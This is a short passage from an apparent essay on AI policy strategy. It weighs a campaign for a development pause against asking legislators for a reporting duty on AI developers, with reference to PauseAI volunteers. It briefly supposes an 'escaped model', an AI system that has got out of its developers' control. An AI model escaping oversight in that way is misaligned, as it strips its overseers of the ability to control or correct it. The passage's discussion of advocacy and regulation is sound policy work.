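A reporting duty would not achieve the same thing as a pause, because it would not stop a company from building a dangerous model. Someone who believes that only a pause can prevent extinction might therefore campaign for one even if their chance of helping to bring it about is tiny. The choice depends heavily on how tiny that chance is, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

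The volunteers can ask for the reporting duty without giving up on a pause. Governments could not enforce a pause without knowing what developers were doing, and an official report of an escaped model might provide the crisis PauseAI is preparing for. A state legislator who agrees with the volunteers could introduce a reporting bill within months, but could offer them at most a resolution if they asked only for a treaty.
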